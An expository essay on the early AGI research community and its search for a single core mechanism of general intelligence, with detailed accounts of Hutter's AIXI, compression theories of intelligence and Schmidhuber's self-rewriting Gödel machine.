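# The early AGI researchers' search for a single mechanism behind general intelligence

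## Who the early AGI researchers were and what they opposed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can solve, and learn to solve, problems across many domains, including ones its makers did not foresee. Several leading AI companies now call it their goal. Fortune (2026) put their combined market value above $1 trillion and said the term is still stubbornly vague. In the early 2000s, a small and rather isolated group of researchers pursued this goal, a few of them running their own companies. Some held the single-mechanism view, which is that general intelligence rests mainly on one compact mechanism that people can discover and program. Others in the group thought this was wrong.

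The early AGI researchers shared a dissatisfaction with narrow AI, meaning systems that each handle one kind of task, such as chess or medical diagnosis. The standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. Craft (2012), in *Stronger*, explains that the machine won by evaluating 200 million moves per second and picking the one most likely to bring it nearer to checkmate. In Craft's view, the engineers made the problem much easier by going straight for the result and bypassing the thinking. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* now lists Deep Blue as superhuman only in a narrow sense, meaning that it is better than any person at chess alone. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity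 of the term AGI to a reaction against such projects.

General intelligence is harder to define than narrow intelligence. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book that gave the group its name, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) describe it as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge, and to reason, in a variety of domains. Part of the idea comes from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this pattern to a single underlying "g factor". Others dispute this and argue that IQ tests largely reflect culture and circumstance. Goertzel and Pennachin relied little on the g factor. They thought human intelligence was "not all that general", since most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but far better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation.

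### How the subject got its name

Ben Goertzel told Muehlhauser, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he took his doctorate in mathematics because the AI that computer science departments favoured in the 1980s had little to do with the kind he wanted to build. He had privately called this kind "real AI" for years, and around 2002 he and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were using that as the working title for a collection of chapters they were editing on the subject. The title was bound to annoy people, since narrow AI is also real, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

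In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel writes that he did not love the phrase. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. But that term implied that programs like Deep Blue were weak, which was an odd way to describe a program that played chess so well. The philosopher John Searle had also already given "strong AI" a different meaning, concerning whether a machine has a mind. Another advantage of Legg's phrase was that it echoed the g factor.

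Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" before Legg did. In his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence might set off a new arms race between powers of roughly equal strength. Goertzel learned of the paper only some years after choosing his own title.

The book has a 2007 copyright date. In the preface, the editors say they are naming a body of work that had no name before. They distinguish it from specialised programs and from purely theoretical work that never reaches the technical details of a running system. They promise little, and most of the projects were in early engineering, with some existing only as designs. Among scientists who thought AGI was possible, serious estimates of how long it would take ranged from five years to centuries.

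In 2006 Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist mainly interested in human immortality, organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field last revised in 2026, says that about 40 people attended and that the people involved in the book and the workshop did not agree on what AGI was or how to achieve it. The first full conference took place at the University of Memphis in 2008, and there has been one every year since.

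### The quarrel with narrow AI

Goertzel and Pennachin disputed the assumption behind most work on narrow AI that solving small, well-defined problems in isolation contributes a great deal to solving the larger problem of general intelligence. They granted that it contributes something, but argued that the separate solutions do not combine as expected, because the best way to build one aspect of mind on its own is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system.

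Suppose one team builds an excellent chess program and another builds an excellent program for reading X-rays. Each program can store its knowledge in whatever form suits its own task. A system that does both tasks, and uses what it learned from one in the other, needs a form of memory that both can share, which neither team had any reason to design. On this argument, someone building a general system would have to rewrite even excellent specialised programs. Goertzel and Pennachin report something similar from their own project, Novamente, where they had to "reinvent" most of the ideas they took from other branches of AI before the ideas would work together.

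This is fairly thin evidence. The introduction appeals to cognitive theory and practical experience in a single sentence and gives no worked comparison there. Peter Voss, who ran a company called Adaptive A.I. and contributed a chapter to Goertzel and Pennachin's volume, argued on practical grounds. Every new application of narrow AI needed slow and expensive custom programming. The resulting system could not learn from experience or from its users, and it broke down when it met data outside the range its designers had planned for, a fault researchers call brittleness. Voss thought a system with general learning abilities would let engineers solve these problems once. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, made a similar complaint from inside the field. In an interview for David Stork's book *HAL's Legacy*, he said that AI had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains",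 a remark Goertzel and Pennachin put at the head of their preface.

AI began with the goal of general intelligence, but researchers turned to specialized work partly because the general projects had disappointed. The General Problem Solver, an early program that broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals, could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, but it learned nothing from solving them. Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to combine all the pieces of a mind in one system and failed. Wang dates the mainstream's move to domain-specific work to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to the difficulty of the original problem. Goertzel and Pennachin thought the Japanese project failed because it lacked a theory of mind. In their view, researchers wrongly concluded that building whole minds was a mistake, though a single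 failure is consistent with either explanation.

Narrow work also let researchers tell whether they were making progress, since a chess program wins or loses. Voss conceded that AGI researchers had no agreed definition of low-level general intelligence, let alone a test for it. He added that researchers had financial and career reasons to choose narrow work, because specialised projects bring results sooner and companies and universities reward results.

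Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, objects to the division between AGI and narrow AI. She told Scientific American that "AGI" worked as "a pejorative", separating researchers with a serious purpose from those supposedly wasting their time on limited aims. Work on some of those aims, including game-playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence in general. The 2007 volume partly supports her. Its editors admit that none of the approaches had been "terribly successful" as AGI, though several had proved useful in specialised domains.

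### Private money and a bad reputation

The group had a poor reputation. Goertzel and Pennachin complained that other researchers treated AGI like a perpetual motion machine. They replied that well-established physical law rules out perpetual motion, whereas no known law rules out general intelligence in software. This is a fair reply to anyone who called the project impossible, but it doesn't address the objection that it was premature. *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024) quotes Legg, from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, as saying that around 2007 a person who talked about general AI seemed "at best eccentric".

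Voss used a mock calculation to explain why so few people worked on the problem. He supposed that 80% of people in AI did not believe in general intelligence and expected a large collection of specific skills instead. Of the remainder, 80% thought human-level AI was impossible, or at least a very long way off. Of those still left, 80% worked on specialised projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of the rest had a poor conceptual framework. This leaves about one researcher in 600. Voss called the calculation a caricature with more than a grain of truth in it.

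Before the conferences began, AGI enthusiasts gathered on two futurist mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, which Shapira identifies as the early community in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. The circle was small, and the same people often worked together. Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, also worked at Voss's company and co-wrote part of Voss's chapter. Some contributors had university posts. Pei Wang taught at Temple University, and Hugo de Garis, who wanted to evolve artificial brains in hardware, was at Utah State. But small firms did much of the building, and they needed income. A start-up called Biomind was already using Novamente's code to analyse genetic data when Novamente was about a quarter finished.

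Goertzel told Muehlhauser that one of his main aims in organising was to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. Klein had tried for some time to interest investors, without success, and decided that the subject needed a higher profile before anyone would fund it. He and Goertzel made the 2006 workshop free so that the right people would come, and covered the costs from their own limited funds, mostly Klein's. At the workshop Goertzel realised how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and in some cases AGI projects, that they had kept from colleagues to protect their reputations.

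Nearly all of this testimony comes from the group itself, whose members felt ignored and may have misjudged how ignored they were. Their isolation was already easing by the time the book appeared. Its editors had noticed small academic workshops on "human-level intelligence", and Wang records a wider revival of interest in general-purpose systems, both inside and outside mainstream AI, between roughly 2004 and 2007.

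### The single-mechanism view

The single-mechanism view is really three claims, and it is easier to judge when they are kept apart:

- **Existence.** General intelligence has a compact core, a small set of principles from which the ability to handle many domains follows.
- **Discovery.** People can find that core by theory, experiment or study of the brain.
- **Sufficiency.** Programming the core yields most of general intelligence, and the system then acquires the rest by learning.

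Someone can accept that a simple principle of intelligence exists but doubt that anyone will discover it, because in the brain it might be too entangled with biological detail to extract. Someone can also accept that it exists and can be discovered but deny that it is sufficient, because a working mind also needs a great deal of special machinery for vision, language and social life. Goertzel and Pennachin leaned towards this second view. They guessed that any AGI with resources as limited as a person's would have many specialised abilities, as people do, though they left open the possibility of a system so good at the general part that it needed no specialised ones. A compact core may also be of little use once found. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's equation for an ideally intelligent agent, fits on a page, but no computer can run it.

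If all three claims hold, a handful of people with little money have a real chance of building a general intelligence. This may have been part of the claims' appeal to people in that position.

Early AGI researchers looked for the core in two places. One was mathematics. The researcher defines intelligence as the maximisation of some quantity by a system that interacts with a changing environment, picks a standard definition of computation, and asks which program would score highest. Goertzel and Pennachin note that for many purposes the choice of quantity makes little difference. They conclude that, for anyone who accepts a definition of this form, creating AGI is basically a matter of using time and memory efficiently. The mathematics is sound, but achieving that efficiency is the whole practical difficulty. A program could in theory find the best course of action by trying every possible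 program, but it would take far too long to run.

The other place was the brain, the one known example of a general intelligence. Goertzel and Pennachin thought that engineers might be able to simulate a human brain atom by atom between 2030 and 2050, if Kurzweil's projections for scanners and computers held up. This would not require understanding how the brain produces intelligence. It would work just as well if the brain used a thousand unrelated tricks, so its success would not be evidence for a single mechanism. Someone who believes in a single mechanism has to study the brain, identify a general principle, and program that principle without the biology. The principle might be a learning algorithm, a fixed procedure that changes a system's behaviour in response to data or experience.

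Wang points out that people who copy the brain's structure may work hard to reproduce biological details that an AI system does not need, while people who start from general principles may find that intelligence has too many aspects for any single theory to explain.

The founding volume includes both supporters and opponents of the single-mechanism view. Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who both start from mathematical theory, come closest to it. Wang builds on a single logic and describes the "unified" strategy as starting with a core system based on one technique and extending it step by step. Keith Hoyes emphasises the ability to simulate changing three-dimensional scenes and treats most other human mental abilities as offshoots of it. Among the opponents, the editors favour an integrative approach, building general intelligence from several different mechanisms designed to work together.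 Eliezer Yudkowsky describes intelligence as a system of many interdependent, specialised processes.

Voss is harder to place because he denied that general intelligence was "one single, brilliant knock-out invention" and said that it emerges when several essential components work together. Yet he also believed that a core set of cognitive abilities would be enough, and that once engineers had it running, the system could learn much of the rest. This is close to the sufficiency claim, with a slightly larger core. These designs contradicted one another thoroughly, and Goertzel and Pennachin, after looking them over, told their readers that a good percentage of the authors had to be "significantly wrong on significant points".

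The evidence consists of texts, not surveys, so it is uncertain how common the single-mechanism view was among these researchers. Counting chapters does not settle the question, because the editors chose the contributors, deliberately included people who disagreed with them, and acknowledged that some significant researchers were missing. The contributors were also presenting their own designs, and a chapter about one idea can make its author look more single-minded than he was.

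## Marcus Hutter's equation for intelligence, AIXI

Marcus Hutter first described AIXI, his equation for an ideally intelligent agent, in a March 2000 report and later explained it in a chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's volume. AIXI is probably the book's most literal version of the single-mechanism view, since a one-line equation defines the whole agent.

Hutter (2003) began *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* by supposing that computing power was unlimited. Perfect chess would then be trivial because a program could search every line of play, but driving a car would still be hard because nobody has stated the problem exactly. Hutter concluded that researchers had never properly defined the problem of AI, and offered AIXI as a definition.

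### How the agent chooses

In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much total reward as possible. The environment can be almost anything, such as a game, a maze or a person handing out points, and the agent starts without knowing its rules.

If the agent knew the rules of its environment, ordinary decision theory would be enough. The agent would consider every sequence of actions and every way the environment might respond, weight each total reward by its probability, and choose the action with the highest average. Because the agent doesn't know the rules, Hutter had to find a substitute for them.

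AIXI makes predictions using Solomonoff induction, a method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data and discards any whose output contradicts the data. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The forecast is the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

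This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the rule to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an example from intelligence tests, in which nearly everyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

If some program generates the data, the predictions of Solomonoff's method converge on the right ones. Over the infinite future, the squared errors add up to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest such program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most 347.

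AIXI applies the same weighting to environments that respond to actions. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the agent's choice in cycle $t$ like this:

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, each with the number of its cycle, and $a_t^*$ is the action the agent takes now.
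- $m$ is the number of further cycles the agent looks ahead.
- $U$ is the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- $q$ is a program that represents one possible environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards.
- $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the history so far and continue with one particular future. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future. The sums on the left average over what the environment might return, and each "max" picks the best action for its cycle. "Arg max" gives the action with the highest value.

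In a toy example of the steps, an agent has two buttons, Left and Right, and the environment returns only a reward. There are three candidate programs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |

The agent presses Left and receives 1. Program C predicted 0, so it drops out. That leaves A and B, weighted four to one, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If only one cycle remains, Left has an expected reward of 1 and Right has an expected reward of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the agent presses Left again.

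With ten cycles left, the agent presses Right instead. Pressing Left every time is worth 10. Trying Right once and then keeping to whichever button is better earns nothing in the first cycle and 9 afterwards if A is true, and 30 in total if B is true. The average is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2, which is more than 10. Exploration follows from maximising reward over a long enough future, so the formula contains no separate instruction to explore.

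### A score for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter used AIXI to supply the kind of definition that Voss had found missing. They took intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned the phrase into a number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length of the shortest program that describes it. The score, $\Upsilon$, is therefore the agent's average performance across all environments in $E$, with simpler ones weighted more heavily.

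Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation. That learner improves if its table covers the last two cycles instead of one, because it can then exploit patterns such as a reward for alternating between two actions.

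An agent improves again if it looks two rewards ahead. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom brings a small reward in every cycle, climbing brings none, and sliding down brings 16 times the reward that resting would bring in that cycle. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom. On this measure, a better chess program hardly counts as progress, whereas remembering more or planning further ahead does, because it helps in many environments at once.

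The ranking is sensible for such simple designs. Legg and Hutter found that it is usually difficult to prove which of two more complex agents scores higher. They did not know where a person would rank, but suggested that a person might not score far above some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. Legg and Veness later tried to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which was not straightforward because nobody can calculate $K$ exactly.

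The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters because the sum has infinitely many terms and the weights largely determine which agents score well.

### What the calculation costs

No computer can run AIXI, because the agent would have to run every program to find out which ones fit the history. Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify those in advance.

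Better engineering would not remove the obstacle, because no program can learn every computable pattern. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows this with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prediction program, a second program can build a sequence by repeatedly choosing a next bit to which the first gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is therefore computable, but the first program never learns it. People can approximate Solomonoff's predictions with more and more calculation, but they can't tell at any stage how close they have come.

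Hutter therefore designed a version with limits, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. It works as follows:

1. Search through all possible proofs up to a fixed length, and keep every program for which there is a proof that its estimates of future reward are never too high.
2. Discard the programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to $t$ steps. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
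4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl is at least as good as any program that stays within the limits and has such a proof. The guarantee does not cover a program that acts well but lacks such a proof.

Each cycle takes on the order of $t \times 2^l$ steps. If $l$ is 100 bits, about as much information as 12 characters of text, there are roughly 10<sup>30</sup> programs to run. A computer that ran a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. The initial search for proofs typically takes even longer. Hutter thought a direct implementation was possible, at best, in toy environments.

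Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI by replacing both halves of the formula. To plan, their agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures at random and concentrates on the promising ones. To learn, it swaps the set of all programs for a much smaller family of models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. The agent still averages over every model in the family and gives simpler ones more weight.

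"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" reports tests of an agent on eight small problems whose rules it wasn't given. In "Tiger", a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other, and the agent can listen, at a penalty of 1, for a clue that is right 85% of the time. Another problem is Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards. For five of the problems, the table shows how much experience and time the agent needed to play nearly optimally on a workstation of the period.

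| Problem | Cycles of experience | Search time per move | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Noughts and crosses against random play | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The best possible average in Kuhn poker against the agent's opponent is one eighteenth, or about 0.056. The agent matched or beat two rival general-purpose learners on all eight problems. In a version of Pac-Man where it could sense only its immediate surroundings, it also learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

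These results countered doubts that the theory could guide a working design, but they are weaker evidence for a single mechanism. Five million cycles is a lot of practice for a game with three cards, and the agent was feasible only because its designers gave up the universal set of programs. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) describes a later version that makes it easier for designers to supply background knowledge. This is useful, but it moves the design further from a learner that starts with none.

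Theorists still work on the ideal agent. AIXI and similar agents predict the environment and then plan, whereas most practical agents learn directly which actions lead to reward. Kim (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describes the first agent that learns directly and is proven to eventually act close to optimally in general environments. Kim treats AIXI as a theoretical model of powerful goal-driven systems.

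### Whether AIXI solves the problem in principle

Hutter wrote that the theory had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". This large claim depends on whether AIXI really would be the best agent if someone could run it.

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any universal learner. For example, if all strings of 20 bits are equally likely, then whatever the first 19 bits are, exactly one string continues with 0 and one with 1, so every predictor of the last bit is right half the time. A learner can beat chance only by favouring some worlds over others, and it then does worse in the worlds it does not favour.

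The usual reply is that real environments are regular. Nearly all long strings have no pattern, so an average that counts them equally is a poor guide to a world with seasons, grammar and physical laws. Solomonoff induction gives more weight to worlds that a short program can generate. This is a good reply, but a learner still needs assumptions, as the theorem shows. Sterkenburg notes that even the broad claim that a computable process generates the data is an assumption, and that it is hard to assess.

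Another defence compares Solomonoff induction with other predictors and does not rely on the claim about nature. Any forecasting method that people design must be computable, and Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a fixed amount. It therefore does well wherever any program does well. Sterkenburg objects that the universal predictor is not itself computable, so people cannot use it, and concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that no accessible method will predict substantially better than universal induction. A better predictor would have to contain information about the data to come, and any procedure people could follow is very unlikely to produce one. Both arguments can be right, in which case Solomonoff induction can serve as a standard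 for judging predictors even though people cannot use it to make predictions.

AIXI is also more sensitive than Solomonoff induction to the choice of reference machine $U$, which determines the language programs are written in and therefore their lengths. The choice hardly matters for prediction, because changing the machine alters the number of errors by at most a constant. Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI depended on the choice only "slightly", but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a bad choice can ruin the agent's performance.

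The toy example shows how if we add a program D, under which Left gives a reward of 1 but a single press of Right ends all rewards for good. D might be long and carry little weight on an ordinary machine, but on a machine where D is one bit long, its weight is 1/2. With ten cycles left, trying Right is now worth about 3.1 and staying with Left is still worth 10, so the agent stays with Left. Since A, B and D all predict the same reward for Left, nothing the agent sees will ever lower D's weight. If B is the true environment, the agent misses two thirds of the available reward to avoid a punishment that does not exist.

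Leike and Hutter proved in general that for any computable way of behaving, there is a reference machine on which AIXI will keep to that behaviour as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from it. For example, AIXI could predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing. On some reference machines, an agent that does nothing gets almost the maximum intelligence score, and on others AIXI gets almost the minimum. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a choice of weights that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

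Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A rule that accepts only machines able to imitate an ordinary machine with a short translation program would not exclude the harmful machine. When the tiny reward is one thousandth of the maximum, the harmful machine needs at most ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one.

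More exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a candidate environment at random according to its weight and acts for a time as if it were the true one. But to explore thoroughly, an agent sometimes has to do things it already considers very probably harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it might still serve as a gold standard.

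AIXI gives only limited support to the claim that a single mechanism exists, one of the three claims behind the single-mechanism view. It shows that ideal behaviour can be defined compactly, given a choice of machine, but not that a mechanism efficient enough for a real computer is compact. Hutter recognised this and thought practical systems should have special-purpose methods from the start, probably many of them. He also raised the possibility that evolution had used enormous computation to build useful information into human genes, in which case it might be impossible to derive an efficient algorithm from a simple definition.

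### Compression as an account of intelligence

The link between prediction and compression is the part of the theory that has most influenced current research. If a model gives probability $p$ to the symbol that comes next, a standard coding method can store that symbol in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Better predictions therefore make smaller files, and the smallest possible file is the shortest program that prints the data.

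In 2006, Hutter launched the Hutter Prize, which rewards people who compress a file of Wikipedia text further than before, on the premise that compressing information well is equivalent to intelligence. The prize inspired *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which tackles abstract visual puzzles by using a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor.

Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so their training is also training in compression. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), they are by far the most effective text compressors today. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between models' compression and their scores on tests of knowledge, common sense, coding and mathematics. Hutter's premise would predict this, but it is still a correlation, and more data and compute may well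 improve both compression and scores. The relationship also leaves out part of what current systems can do, since models achieve far more with tools and feedback than they would alone, as *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) points out.

In practice, the equivalence between prediction and compression also holds better in one direction than the other. Compressors built from language models work well, but language models built from ordinary compressors predict poorly. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives a more exact equivalence between good language models and good monotone compressors, a particular kind of compressor.

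Not every compression amounts to understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) contrasts Kepler, whose laws compressed the records of planetary motion, with a stenographer who copies the same records in shorthand. Both make the records shorter, but only Kepler's version explains anything about planets. A believer in compression can answer that Kepler's version is much shorter and also covers observations nobody has made yet. That seems right, but it means that the kind of compression matters, not only whether the records were compressed.

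Researchers disagree about whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) says they don't. On that view, a model captures statistical regularities and loses detail, and does not find the programs that generated the data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) argues that Solomonoff's method can't describe how a model learns from a large collection of texts because it has no training stage, and proposes an extended version that can.

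In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) ask how much of the theory still holds when the learner is imperfect. Suppose a network trains on sequences from many sources, each with its own probability. A perfectly trained network would make the same predictions as a weighted average over the sources. If the sources were all computable processes, weighted by simplicity, this would be Solomonoff induction. A real network falls short by some amount, $\eta$. Li and Teng prove that the extra prediction error, averaged over all sources, is at most on the order of $\eta$, but for a single source with probability $w$ it can be as large as $\eta/w$.

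The difference is large for rare sources. A source whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million, so a shortfall of 0.01 could produce an error of around 10,000 on that source while barely affecting the average. Li and Teng think this helps explain why models with excellent average scores can fail badly on unusual tasks. It also gives developers a reason to create extra training data for important tasks that rarely appear in ordinary text.

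## Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself

A research grant held by Jürgen Schmidhuber, the scientific director of IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, supported Hutter's work on AIXI. Schmidhuber admired the theory but objected that AIXItl, Hutter's version with limits on program length and running time, searches for proofs by a fixed procedure that it can never improve. He estimated that this procedure typically slows AIXItl down by a factor of far more than 10<sup>1000</sup>. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) therefore proposed a program that can rewrite all of its own software, including the part that looks for improvements.

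Schmidhuber wanted to take people out of the design of learning algorithms. Every existing method had a fixed core that only a human could replace, but the Gödel machine would replace its own. It is a design for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and uses the gain to improve it further. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, he describes the machine as in some sense a formal version of I. J. Good's 1965 remarks about an "intelligence explosion".

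The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how to write mathematical statements that refer to themselves. Schmidhuber's machine uses self-reference to prove theorems about its own code.

### What the machine contains

The machine starts with two programs that share its running time. One deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, even AIXItl. The other searches for proofs. The machine also holds a list of axioms, statements that a proof may take for granted, which cover:

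- the hardware, including what each instruction does to the memory and what it costs
- the software the machine starts with, including the proof searcher
- whatever the designers know about the environment
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability
- the goal, which is usually to maximise the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

A program can contain a complete description of itself, though this may sound circular. Schmidhuber points out that it can include a routine that prints all of its own code.

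The searcher tries out short programs, called proof techniques, that build proofs line by line. A proof technique can add an axiom, apply a rule of logic to earlier lines, or record what it has just read in the machine's memory. It has no way of adding an invalid step, so checking a finished proof is trivial. It can also write a candidate for the machine's new software, which Schmidhuber calls the *switchprog*. The machine runs the candidate only if a proof ends in a line of this form:

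$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit} = 1),\ Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit} = 0),\ Env(t_1)]$$

- $u$ is the expected total reward from then on.
- $s(t_1)$ is the full contents of the machine's memory at time step $t_1$, and $Env(t_1)$ is the state of the environment.
- The switchbit is a single bit of memory. Setting it to 1 starts the candidate, and leaving it at 0 lets the present software carry on.
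- $\oplus$ means "with this bit set as shown".

The line therefore means that switching at step $t_1$ brings more expected reward than not switching. The proof only has to show which amount is larger, without calculating either.

### One rewrite, step by step

Suppose a machine runs for 1,000,000 steps and earns one point whenever it presses a lever. The lever needs 10 steps to reset. The machine's first software is inefficient and spends much of its time on proof search, so it presses the lever only once every 100 steps.

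1. A proof technique writes a candidate program that abandons the proof search and presses the lever every 10 steps. Installing it would take 1,000 steps.
2. The technique works out what the machine would earn by switching at step 100,000. There would be 900,000 steps left, minus 1,000 for the installation, which is enough for 89,900 presses.
3. It works out the most the machine could earn by not switching. The axioms describe the searcher, so suppose they allow a proof that no other rewrite could happen before step 105,000. Until then the old software would earn 50 points. Even a perfect program that installed itself instantly at that moment would earn only 89,500 more, for a total of 89,550.
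4. Since 89,900 is more than 89,550, the proof is complete. A checking routine confirms that step 100,000 has not yet passed, waits for it, and hands control to the candidate.

The machine has now deleted its proof searcher, so it will never improve again. In this case nothing is lost, because no program could press the lever faster. In a richer environment, a useful candidate might keep the searcher and speed it up, or make the machine run experiments to learn more about its surroundings.

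The third step is unusual because the Gödel machine must compare a change with everything its own search might still find, while most methods of improvement compare it with the current state.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's theorem explicitly assumes that people can write the goal down formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning no contradiction follows from them. Under those conditions, whenever the machine rewrites itself, the expected reward is higher than if it waited for the searcher to produce an alternative. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal" because the machine can't get stuck by making a small improvement that rules out a bigger one.

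The proof of the theorem takes only a few lines. Not switching means continuing the search, so the value of not switching already accounts for every rewrite the search could lead to. The value of switching likewise accounts for any later rewrites the new software might make.

The theorem guarantees less than the phrase "globally optimal" suggests. It compares a rewrite only with what the machine's present searcher would find, so a mediocre rewrite can count as optimal if the searcher is too slow to find a better one in time. It also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

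Consistency is also a weak requirement, since consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. If the real lever snapped after 1,000 fast presses and the axioms left this out, the machine would correctly derive from them that it should switch, and then break the lever. The designers have to describe the hardware, the environment and the goal accurately before the machine starts.

### Reusing old solutions: the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

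The machine needs an initial proof searcher, which Schmidhuber adapted from a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin's search gives every possible program a probability, usually higher for shorter programs, and divides the running time in proportion. A program with a probability of one in a thousand gets a thousandth of the time. If nothing works, the search doubles the total time and tries again. The method is weak in that it starts from nothing on every new problem.

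*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) presents a version that learns from earlier problems, known as OOPS. OOPS permanently stores each program that solves a task. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on fresh programs. Any program can run the stored ones, or copy and edit them. It can also change the probabilities of the instructions that might come next, so the beginning of a program can guide the search for the rest of it. OOPS is at most about eight times slower than an ideal search that never gives a program more than its share of the time.

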